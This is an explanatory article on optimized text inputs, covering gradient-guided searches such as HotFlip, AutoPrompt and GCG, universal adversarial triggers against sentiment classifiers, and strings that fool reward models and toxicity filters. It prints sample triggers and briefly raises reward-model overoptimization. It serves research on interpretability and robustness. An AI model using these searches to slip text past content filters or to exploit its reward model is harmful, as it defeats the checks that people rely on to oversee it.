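# Optimized inputs for text classifiers, reward models and language-model features

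## What is an optimized text input, and why look at one?

An optimized text input is a string of text that a computer program finds by searching for the highest score a model will give. The model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs numbers, and people have attached a meaning to some of those numbers, such as how favourable a film review is or how well an answer serves the person who asked. The program tries strings and keeps whatever scores higher, so unlike a favourable review written by a person or a chatbot, the final string may be one that nobody would write or could read.

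The idea comes from work on images. *DORA* (2022), a paper on image networks, traces it to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. It is usually called activation maximization, and it means searching for the input that makes a chosen output or internal quantity of a network as large as possible. The search is harder for text because of how models take in text.

### Tokens, vectors and scores

Before a text model computes anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. These are words, pieces of words, symbols or control codes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In the textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe byte-pair encoding, a widely used way to build that list. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a training corpus, merges it into a new token, and repeats. In their toy corpus "set new new renew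 reset renew", the letters n and e are adjacent four times, so "ne" is the first new token. "New" is the second, and two merges later the procedure adds the prefix "re". Real tokenizers run tens of thousands of merges and end with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Most common English words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o uses one token for "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence and two for "Anyhow" at the start of one. The same text can also be written as different token sequences. The tokenizer always turns "new" into the same single token, but "n", "e", "w" is also a valid sequence, so a program that searches over token sequences can find ones that no typed text would produce.

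The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, write the lookup as E = XM. M is the table, with one row per word of the vocabulary (1,024 numbers per row in the network they studied). X has one row for each position in the text, all zeros except for a 1 that selects a row of M. Everything after the lookup is smooth arithmetic, so a small change in a vector makes a small change in the output. But a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, because the points between two rows of M correspond to no token. For this reason, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), which applies activation maximization to Google's language model BERT, optimizes vectors rather than words.

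The output depends on the network. A classifier gives each label a score. A sentiment classifier with two labels computes a number z, called the logit, and converts it into the probability that the text is positive, 1/(1 + e^−z). A logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 10 gives 0.99995. Searches often optimize the logit because it can keep rising after the probability levels off near 1.

A reward model gives a single number to an answer, in light of the question. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, describe the training data: a prompt with two or more answers sampled from a language model, and a judgment about which is better. In one of their examples the prompt asks what malaria is. The preferred answer cites a public health page, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Training adjusts the reward r so that preferred answers come out higher, usually by fitting

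P(answer a beats answer b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If a scores 2 points higher, the model therefore predicts that people will prefer it 88 percent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the reward has no natural zero and no ceiling.

Language models also contain quantities that nobody assigned a meaning to beforehand. Each layer computes a vector of activations for each token, and each entry of that vector is a neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treat a neuron as a special case of a direction. Any vector v defines a direction, and its dot product with the activations measures how far the text points that way. A neuron or direction that responds to some pattern in the input is a feature. Researchers also extract features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations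 as a few active components, each called an SAE latent.

We have to find out empirically what a feature responds to, and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) explains why this became pressing. Older language systems used properties that people could name, such as word classes and syntactic categories, and in principle one could read off the weight each received. A neural network goes from embeddings to an output for the sentence through intermediate steps that have no labels.

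### The problem and its size

Write V for the vocabulary, n for the number of tokens and f(x) for the score of a string x. The problem is to find

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in Vⁿ,

that is, the string of n tokens whose score no other string of that length exceeds. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and changes the network's weights. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that activation maximization reverses this, with the weights frozen and the input free to move.

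The same formula applies to every target, with a different f for each. For a sentiment classifier, f can be the logit of "positive". For a reward model, f is the reward of x as an answer to a fixed question. For a feature, f is the activation at a chosen position in the string. A trigger is a short string that pushes a classifier toward one label whatever text it is attached to. To find one, f is the classifier's score for that label, averaged over many texts with x attached.

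With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a program can score every one-token string in a single pass. There are 16 billion two-token strings, and at ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence, there are 128,000¹⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹. Scoring them all at a billion strings a second would take more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe. Existing text contains only a tiny fraction of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, mention searchable corpora of 5 trillion tokens. Such a corpus contains at most 5 trillion different ten-token strings, about one in 10³⁸ of those possible.

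Nobody can enumerate that space, and f has many local peaks, so practical searches use the network's gradients as a guide and stop when the score no longer improves. For strings longer than one or two tokens, "the highest-scoring string" nearly always means the best string a search found, and a better one may exist.

### Measuring fluency

Nothing in f(x) favours readable text, so researchers who want to control for readability, or just report it, measure it with a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole string. Jurafsky and Martin cite the example of a sentence beginning "all of a sudden I notice three guys", which gets a far higher probability than the same words scrambled.

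Longer strings have lower probabilities simply because they are longer, so the usual measures average over tokens. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each token that actually occurs. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy. Here is a small example with invented probabilities:

| String | Probability of each token in turn | Bits per token | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
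|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat down | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| down the sat cat | 1/64, 1/16, 1/4096, 1/1024 | 6, 4, 12, 10 | 8 | 256 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. According to the lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token in the text probability 1, and it equals the vocabulary size if the model gives all possible tokens equal probability. Perplexity can exceed the vocabulary size if the model gives high probability to other tokens, making the text less likely than it would be under a uniform guess.

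In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the language model Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of twelve-token stretches of the Pile, a large text corpus. The average was 3.7 in natural-log units, a perplexity of about 40. They treat anything below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as within the range of ordinary text. These figures are higher than those for whole documents because a short string gives the model little context to predict from.

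These numbers also give a rough estimate of how rare readable text is. If ordinary text has about 40 plausible choices for each token, there are about 40¹⁰, or 10¹⁶, ordinary ten-token strings among the 10⁵¹ possible ones. The vocabularies differ and the estimate could be off by several orders of magnitude, but clearly almost none of the strings available to a search that ignores fluency are readable.

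Thompson and colleagues therefore put a penalty into the objective. In place of f(x) their search maximizes

f(x) − λ · (cross-entropy of x).

At λ = 0 this is the original problem. As λ grows, the search favors more probable text, even if it scores lower. They found no reliable rule for setting λ in advance, because the right value depends on the feature and on how fluent the researcher wants the text to be. Their program therefore runs a range of values side by side.

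Low perplexity is only a proxy for fluency. A repeated phrase becomes easy to predict and gets low perplexity without being good prose, while a grammatical sentence full of unusual names gets high perplexity. Perplexities from models with different vocabularies are also not comparable.

### Three ways to see what a model has learned

A researcher can investigate what a network associates with "positive", or with some unnamed feature, in three ways. The first is to run the network over a large body of existing text and read the highest-scoring passages, called the top dataset examples. The second is to have a language model generate text with the property and read the samples. The third is to search for an optimized input. *DORA* calls maximizers from a dataset "data-aware" and synthetic ones "data-agnostic". In the notation above, top dataset examples and optimized inputs solve the same argmax,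 over a corpus and over all of Vⁿ respectively, while sampling from a language model does not solve an argmax.

Top dataset examples are real text, and one pass over the corpus finds them for thousands of features at once. But they are limited to what the corpus contains, and Poerner and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead researchers. If every sentence in the corpus is grammatical, a neuron's top examples will be too, and a researcher may conclude that the neuron tracks syntax when it would respond just as well to the words alone. If a neuron responds to both food words and sports words, which rarely appear in the same sentence, its top examples may include only one of the two.

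The choice of corpus can change which concept a neuron seems to represent. Bolukbasi and colleagues took neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT and read the sentences that activated it most in several collections. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were historical statements that began with a date, and in a sample of online novels they described characters handling documents and other objects. The researchers also annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets came from neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for randomly chosen directions, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. If random directions produce patterns as often as neurons do, a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron for that concept.

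Samples from a generator show what is typical, because each string appears roughly in proportion to its probability. A ten-token string with a perplexity of 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so sampling will practically never produce it, however high its score. If the generator and the classifier are separate models, the samples also reflect what the generator associates with "positive", which may differ from what the classifier has learned. Ranking the samples by the classifier's score helps, but the candidates still all come from the generator.

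Optimized inputs have neither restriction, so they can reveal, as Thompson and colleagues note, triggers so rare that only a scan of an enormous corpus would catch them, and combinations of phrases that no writer would put together. They may also help identify what causes a response. In a real review, praise appears alongside other features (length, punctuation, the name of an actor), and a high score does not show which of these mattered. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* claims that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, because the search keeps only changes that affect the score. That would answer Belinkov and Glass's complaint that most analysis of language networks measures correlation. The claim holds better for the whole string than for each token, since some tokens may remain from the search's starting point only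 because they did not lower the score.

An optimized input can also mislead. Thompson and colleagues warn that the inputs that activate a feature most strongly may not represent how it usually behaves. For example, a neuron might respond moderately to a dozen unrelated things and very strongly to one, and the optimized input would show only that one. The search may also miss whole regions of the input space. If the resulting text is unreadable, someone still has to work out which part of it the network responded to.

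### Why the highest scores matter

People build models that score text so that they can produce text that scores higher. When developers train a raw language model to be an assistant, Jurafsky and Martin explain, they first fit a model of human preferences and then use it to finetune the language model so that high-reward answers become more likely. A sentiment or toxicity classifier can steer generation in a similar way. Anyone trying to get a text past a toxicity filter is also looking for an extreme score, in this case the lowest.

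A reward model is trained on human judgments of answers that a language model produced. These judgments roughly determine the score on similar text, but across the rest of the 10⁵¹ possible inputs, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. This extrapolation hardly matters while training only moves the language model among ordinary answers. Under stronger optimization, the model may drift to text unlike anything the annotators saw, and then it matters a good deal whether the highest-scoring text is still good. AI safety researchers worry more generally that a slightly wrong account of human values could have a worthless optimum. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original language model, so a training run explores far less than all of Vⁿ. How much an unrestricted search reveals about a training run therefore depends on how strongly training optimizes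 the score.

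## How do you search for the highest-scoring string?

Most search programs start from some string, change a token, and keep the change if the score goes up. The hard part is choosing which changes to test. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ten-token string has about 1.28 million possible single-token changes, and testing each one takes a forward pass (one run of the network from input to score).

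With images, the gradient solves this problem. The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to every number in the input, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of it. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to the input and repeats. A program can do the same to a token's embedding, but after one step the vector no longer matches any token. Rounding to the nearest token after each small step usually gives back the original token. Poerner and colleagues tried rounding only at the end, but the optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of just 0.24 to the closest real word (1 would mean the same direction), and the resulting strings scored poorly. Because neither kind of rounding works well, a text search has to move directly from one token to another.

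### Scoring every token

Scoring every token in the vocabulary finds the highest-scoring one-token string. For a longer string of, say, ten tokens, a program can hold nine fixed, score all 128,000 choices for the remaining one, keep the best, and move to the next position. One sweep over the string takes 1.28 million forward passes, and the search stops once no single change helps, even if changing two tokens together would. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores "not bad" highly but gives low scores to "not" and "bad" when either appears with other words. A search that changes one word at a time may never find "not bad", because it would first have to accept a lower-scoring string.

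### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without leaving the set of real tokens. Their program computes the gradient once, at the current string, and uses it to estimate what every possible swap would do. If g is the gradient with respect to the current token's embedding, then

estimated change in score = (new embedding − old embedding) · g.

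Here is an example of one swap, with invented numbers. Each embedding has two entries, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, 2). We need a score function to compute the last column, so suppose a token with embedding (a, b) scores 0.5a + 2b − 3b², which has this gradient at (1, 0).

| Candidate | New minus old | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
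| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The candidate with the best estimate is actually the worst of the three, and choosing it would lower the score. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the current token and the new one. In this example the score bends downward along the second coordinate, and you can only see this by running a forward pass.

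The swap estimate is attractive because it takes little computation. One forward pass, one backward pass and a dot product with each row of the embedding table give an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) note that the dot products took less computation than a forward pass for all the models they studied. They also found that the swap estimate converged faster than projected gradient descent, which alternates gradient steps with a return to real tokens.

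Since the estimate can be wrong, later programs use it only to draw up a shortlist. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) takes the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the network on each, and keeps the one with the highest actual score. The researchers used this method to study what language models know before anyone trains them for a task. In one experiment, the program looked for three to six tokens that, placed after a film review, would lead the model to fill in a blank with a word that matched the review's sentiment. With the tokens it found, Meta's RoBERTa classified 91.4 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 percent for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Trying out the settings for this experiment took two days on eight graphics cards.

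### Beam search

A greedy search keeps one string and always makes the best next change. Beam search extends several strings at each step and keeps the b best results. A string that scores lower than another after one change can therefore still lead to the higher score after three.

Using the swap estimate, Ebrahimi and colleagues need only about b × r forward passes, and as many backward passes, to make r changes with b beams. Testing every change directly would take b × r × L × V forward passes, where L is the length of the text and V is the size of the vocabulary. For 10 beams, 5 changes, 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 50 of each kind of pass, compared with 64 million forward passes. They attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters, so their program swapped letters. Changing the d in "mood" to a P changed the classifier's label for one article from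 "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent. With 10 beams and changes to at most a tenth of the characters, they made the classifier at least 90 percent confident in a wrong label for more than 90 percent of the articles. Greedy search did worse, especially when they required high confidence.

Wallace and colleagues apply the same combination to triggers. Their program starts with a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of texts with the trigger attached, and shortlists candidates for each position. It then works through the positions from left to right, scoring each beam with real forward passes. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) applies this procedure to a classifier for contract clauses and finds that longer triggers have more effect. It also bars word fragments and control codes from the shortlist.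 This makes the triggers somewhat weaker, as expected, because the best string from a smaller vocabulary cannot score higher than the best string from the full one.

Beam search can also work without gradients. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) describe a version called BEAST that builds a string from left to right by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. They kept 128 strings and tried 32 continuations of each. BEAST is fast, but it never revises earlier tokens.

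### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has become the standard point of comparison. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) and *ADAPT* both describe the loop:

1. Start from a string of fixed length, often random tokens.
2. Run the network forward and backward once, and estimate the effect of every swap at every position.
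3. Shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates at each position.
4. Build a batch of candidates, each with one swap: pick a position at random, then a token at random from its shortlist.
5. Run the network on every candidate, keep the best one, and go back to step 2.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt in step 4, where it samples swaps from all positions at once and isn't limited to the tokens with the best estimates. Cardoso and colleagues ran it with ten tokens and k = 512, which gave a shortlist of 5,120 swaps, and tested 32 of them per step.

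### Blending tokens with Gumbel-softmax

Another approach makes the choice of token continuous. At each position, the program uses a weighted mixture of all the rows of the embedding table instead of a single row, and adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient ascent. At the end, it picks the token with the largest weight for each position.

Poerner and colleagues ran into two problems with the simple versions. If the weights are unconstrained, they grow very large or turn negative, and the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. A softmax fixes this by making the weights positive and making them sum to 1. But the best mixture may then be spread across many tokens, and the token with the largest weight may not score well by itself.

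Their solution was Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise and a temperature. If w is the vector of weights after the softmax, the network receives the mixture

p = softmax((log w + noise) / τ),

where each noise value is −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. This noise has a useful property: the token with the largest entry in p is a random draw with probabilities w. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains the role of the temperature τ. As it falls toward 0 the mixture approaches a single token, and as it rises the mixture becomes uniform. Take invented weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and leave out the noise for a moment. At τ = 1 the mixture is the same as the weights, while at τ = 0.1 the first token already has 99.9 percent. With the noise, the second token dominates in about 30 percent of draws and the third in about 10 percent, so the search keeps trying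 them. The program starts with a high temperature and lowers it slowly, so the gradient is informative early on and the input is close to real tokens by the end.

In a small network trained on image captions, this method found five-word strings that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the caption corpus, but the versions without noise did not. Later results are mixed. Thompson and colleagues report that an attempt on BERT failed, and *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gumbel-softmax and similar methods "generally produced inferior performance" in its own tests on prompts.

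### Learning from scores alone

Computing a gradient requires the network's weights. A researcher who can only submit text and see its score can instead train a second model to propose high-scoring strings. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this with reinforcement learning. A small language model writes a prompt one token at a time, and the target model returns a score for the finished prompt. Training then makes the token choices that led to high scores more likely, updating only one small layer inserted into the model that writes the prompts.

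The scores are noisy, partly because some input texts are easier than others. Deng and colleagues therefore standardize the scores for each input by subtracting the average score of the prompts tried on it and dividing by the standard deviation. With prompts of five tokens, they got higher accuracy than AutoPrompt on every task in their main comparison. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against reward models using only the scores the reward models returned.

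The disadvantage is that each score gives information about only one string, while a gradient gives at least a rough estimate for every possible swap. Unlike a score, though, that estimate can be misleading.

### Searching for score and fluency together

Thompson and colleagues built Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) around their penalized objective, the score minus λ times the cross-entropy. In one experiment, they searched for twelve-token texts that would make Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" without containing it. The score was the logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit. A text beginning "canine not running is shown by" scored 3.24 with a perplexity of 208, and another beginning "canine reading Bh triv" scored 4.62 with a perplexity of 18,840. Their cross-entropies, in natural-log units, are 5.34 and 9.84. The second text wins at λ = 0.1, by 3.64 to 2.71, but the first wins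 at λ = 1, by −2.10 to −5.22. The order changes at a λ of about 0.31, which could not have been known before the search.

EPO therefore keeps a population of strings, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, each string produces 32 children by GCG-style swaps. For each λ, EPO then selects the child with the best penalized score from all 256. The selected child may come from a parent kept for a different λ, so a string found while searching for high scores can also improve the fluent end of the range. The same child may be selected for several values of λ, and forbidding this made the results much worse. The final strings form an approximate Pareto frontier, a set in which no string beats another on both score and fluency. With a single string and λ = 0, the procedure reduces to GCG.

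### How reliable are these searches?

We usually can't tell how close a search came to the maximum, because nobody knows the maximum. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested several search methods on a task where the answer is known. They fed a random string of one to ten tokens to a small language model, recorded its output logits, and had each method search for the input that reproduces them. Only the original string should match perfectly. Of 10,000 strings, GCG recovered 11.8 percent exactly, and two other established methods, ARCA and PEZ, recovered 10.1 and 14.1 percent.

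The researchers' own method, SODA, recovered 79.5 percent. It adjusts softmax mixtures of tokens, much like the versions that failed for Poerner and colleagues, but it also shrinks the weights at each step and periodically resets the optimizer. Without the shrinking, its success rate fell to 20 percent. So a poor result with one of these methods may reflect its settings more than the approach. Even SODA found only 13.6 percent of the ten-token strings.

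This test is stricter than most real uses because it counts a near miss as a failure. In a search for "positive" text, many different strings may score nearly as well as the best one. The test shows that the programs often miss the best string, but not how much lower the strings they find score.

Cardoso and colleagues studied GCG's failures by testing how well its gradient estimates predict useful token swaps. They took strings from earlier GCG runs on SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B, drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, and recorded which swaps raised the activation. A token near the top of this shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, though the largest gains clustered at the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, improvements were more common among the better ranks. The estimate is therefore good enough to narrow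 256,000 tokens to a thousand, and it sometimes ranks an excellent swap near the top, but it orders the shortlist badly. It also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, which a search limited to the shortlist never tries.

The result also depends on chance and on the starting string. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting string, so that only the random choice of candidates differed. The gap between the best and worst of the three runs had a median of 0.20 times the activation of the top dataset example. Starting from a string written by a language model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons. Thompson and colleagues saw a wider spread when they ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

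EPO and ADAPT, the algorithm that Cardoso and colleagues propose, both try to keep the search from settling too early. Every 30 rounds, EPO keeps only one string and rebuilds its population from it. ADAPT starts with several beam searches and keeps their descendants in separate groups, so that one early success can't displace the rest. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps that the language model suggests, which can reach tokens that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT beat GCG on 70 percent of 486 latents. GCG beat EPO on 63 percent, although GCG had the advantage of six independent attempts, while EPO's strings tend to become variants of one another.

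Cardoso and colleagues added fluency penalties of different strengths to GCG to test whether the penalties would also help the search by steering it away from dead ends full of gibberish. Stronger penalties led to lower activations.

A string returned by one of these programs is at best a local optimum, meaning that no single swap improves it. Usually nobody verifies even that, because checking a ten-token string would take 1.28 million forward passes and most runs stop after a fixed number of steps. If a search finds gibberish that outscores every sensible text we have, one forward pass confirms it, but such a string could still exist if the search finds none. Skapars and colleagues call a failed search "ambiguous" in their own task for this reason. A beam search that adds likely tokens and a GCG run that starts from random ones also explore different parts of the space, so when one returns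 readable text and the other gibberish, the difference may come from the search rather than the model under study.

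## What do sentiment and toxicity classifiers respond to at their extremes?

When a search can use any word, the text that a sentiment classifier scores as most negative is a string of insults, and the text it scores as most positive is a string of superlatives. The results are stranger when researchers exclude those words. Toxicity classifiers also depend heavily on particular words, and some of the words that raise their scores are harmless.

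### Triggers with and without sentiment words

Wallace and colleagues introduced universal triggers in 2019. Their main sentiment classifier was a small recurrent network (a type that processes text word by word) trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. They searched for three words that, placed before a positive review, would make the classifier call it negative, and three more that would do the reverse. They excluded every word on a published list of sentiment terms, because a word like "amazing" really does make a review more positive.

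The search for a negative trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the start of positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. The positive trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers had a larger effect. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46 percent with one word and to 13 percent with ten.

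"Zoning" and "tapping" do not express criticism. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the words in this trigger have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. A word this rare can easily appear mostly under one label by chance. For example, a couple of bad reviews of films with the actor Fiennes might be enough to link his surname to the negative label.

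Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the experiment without the ban. They also tried several simpler ways of picking the three words:

| Words before the review | Method | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 91.0% |
| not its forefront | small gradient step, then the nearest real word | 68.0% |
| bad, much, characters | frequent words in negative reviews | 38.1% |
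| bad bad bad | the researchers' own guess | 37.8% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless | random draws, keeping the best | 11.3% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | gradient-guided search | 8.6% |

The random draws did almost as well as the gradient. The program tested each draw on the classifier and kept the most damaging, so the baseline wasn't purely random, but the small gap suggests that many combinations of harsh words work about equally well. The gradient helped more on negative reviews, where "vividly thought-provoking captivating" left 9.3 percent correctly labeled, compared with 20.3 percent for the best random draw.

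"Bad bad bad" does much worse than "lifeless", probably because "bad" also appears in favorable reviews ("not bad", "the bad guys"), while "lifeless" rarely does. The search favors words that separate the two labels cleanly, which may not be the first words people would think of.

The unrestricted search is a better guide to what the classifier has learned to treat as negative, while the restricted search is better at finding errors. When the unrestricted search adds "sucks lifeless lifeless" to the start of a rave review, a person might also be unsure how to label it, so a changed label isn't clearly wrong. The restricted search adds "zoning tapping fiennes" instead, which leaves the review clearly positive, so every changed label is a mistake.

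Arockiaraj and colleagues then searched for triggers that read more like English. They required common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalized phrases to which the language model GPT-2 assigned low probability. They found phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as low as 4 percent. The unrestricted search had only reduced it to 8.6 percent, so it must have missed better strings.

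### Class impressions

A trigger has to outweigh the review that follows it. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) uses no real reviews and searches for the text that a classifier assigns to a class with the most confidence, known as a class impression. This is plain activation maximization, done with the same gradient-guided beam search that Wallace and colleagues used.

One class impression for "positive" was "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion". One for "negative" began "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived ill-fitting" and ended "uncharismatically pileup". Neither is a sentence, but the sentiment of each is easy to recognize.

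A very simple classifier shows why the maximum might look like this. Suppose the classifier gives each word a fixed weight w and adds them up, so that the logit of a text is

z = b + w(word 1) + w(word 2) + … + w(word n).

The highest-scoring text of n words is then the word with the largest weight, repeated n times. Grammar doesn't affect the score, because the formula doesn't depend on word order. A recurrent network is more complex, but "energizes energizes captivated energizes" is close to what the formula predicts.

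To find out which words the search prefers, Singla and colleagues computed the entropy of the label given each word. If 80 percent of a word's appearances are in negative reviews, the entropy is 0.72 bits. At 99 percent it is 0.08 bits, and the word nearly settles the label. Words from class impressions had lower entropy than words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The researchers also used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would by chance:

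PMI = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ].

"Dull" ranks in the 99.99th percentile of words for the negative class, but the average impression word was only in the 78th percentile for negative and the 74th for positive. Singla and colleagues conclude that one can extract the same kind of words from either the dataset or the model, though these averages suggest that the two match only loosely. Part of the gap may come from their formula, which adds 10 to every count to steady the estimates. A word that appears three times, always in negative reviews, is therefore counted as having 13 negative uses and 10 positive ones, which makes it look almost neutral. But the network receives word vectors in which related words lie close together, so a rare word like "uncharismatically" can get a strong score because of its more common neighbors.

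They also searched for triggers using class impressions instead of real reviews. The trigger "useless endurance useless" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6 to 9.6 percent, the same as a trigger found with real data. The researchers had meant to remove sentiment words here too, but they evidently missed "useless".

The same method gave very different output for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For "contradiction", the search returned the premise "zucchini restrooms swimming golds weekday rock 4 seven named dart" and a similarly nonsensical hypothesis. Singla and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because contradiction is a relation between two texts, whereas a sentence like "You'll probably love it" is positive by itself, so there is no list of typical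 contradiction words for the search to find. The inference classifier also had a different design, which could account for some of the difference, but whether a search returns keywords or gibberish seems to depend partly on what the label means.

### More natural triggers

Song and colleagues wanted triggers that would pass for ordinary text. They used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the numbers instead of the words. Their search follows the gradient of the classifier's loss but keeps the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces poor phrases if the numbers move too far. They ran it from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy under attack plus 0.05 times the phrase's cross-entropy under GPT-2, where a lower total is better.

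With sentiment words barred, the eight-word trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0 to 27.0 percent. The method of Wallace and colleagues, which does not require fluent text, cut it to 15.5 percent with eight words. On negative reviews, accuracy fell to 8.6 percent with the more natural trigger and 2.9 percent with the less natural one. The more fluent triggers were therefore less effective, as one would expect, but the difference was not large.

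Human raters judged 44 percent of texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23 percent for the older kind and 83 percent for untouched reviews. "Accident", "empty" and "shut" aren't opinions about a film, but they have gloomy associations, and a list of sentiment words includes only the most explicit vocabulary. The shorter phrase "combined energy efficiency", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 20 percent, is harder to explain by its associations.

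Triggers found with one recurrent network also worked on other networks. They reduced the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. For a network with the same design as the original but trained on a different collection of film reviews, the drops were 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. Some of these associations must therefore come from how people write about films, since a quirk of one network's training would not affect the others.

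### Input reduction

Instead of building up a high-scoring text, input reduction takes a real text apart. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. Record the classifier's label for the full text.
2. Estimate from the gradient how much each word matters to that label.
3. Delete the word that matters least.
4. Repeat for as long as the label stays the same.

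The words left in a reduced text often make no sense, instead of justifying the label as "a delight" would. The procedure ensures that the networks keep their original answers, but people who saw only the reduced texts were less accurate than people who saw the originals. The main experiments used tasks with paired inputs, such as a question and a passage, and sentiment analysis gave similar results.

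The paper attributes this to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes in the input. The way classifiers are trained helps explain both. A sentiment classifier with two labels has to divide a probability of 1 between them, with no option for "impossible to say". Every text in its training data is a complete review with a definite label, so nothing in training determines what it should output for a fragment like "from its". To correct this, the researchers continued training on the reduced texts while maximizing the entropy of the output, which for two labels pushes the probabilities toward 50–50.

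A classifier that assigns a probability of 99 percent to optimized gibberish may do so only because it never learned to give an uncertain answer.

### Toxicity and word lists

Developers train toxicity classifiers on comments that people have labeled as abusive or acceptable. The simplest kind uses the sum of word weights given above, so its weights can be read directly. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, fitted such a classifier to 1.8 million online comments and took the 50,000 tokens with the largest positive weights as a lexicon of toxic words. The words that maximize this classifier's score are already in the list, so finding them requires no search. The list omitted some obviously abusive words, and with 50,000 entries it must include many that nobody would call toxic.

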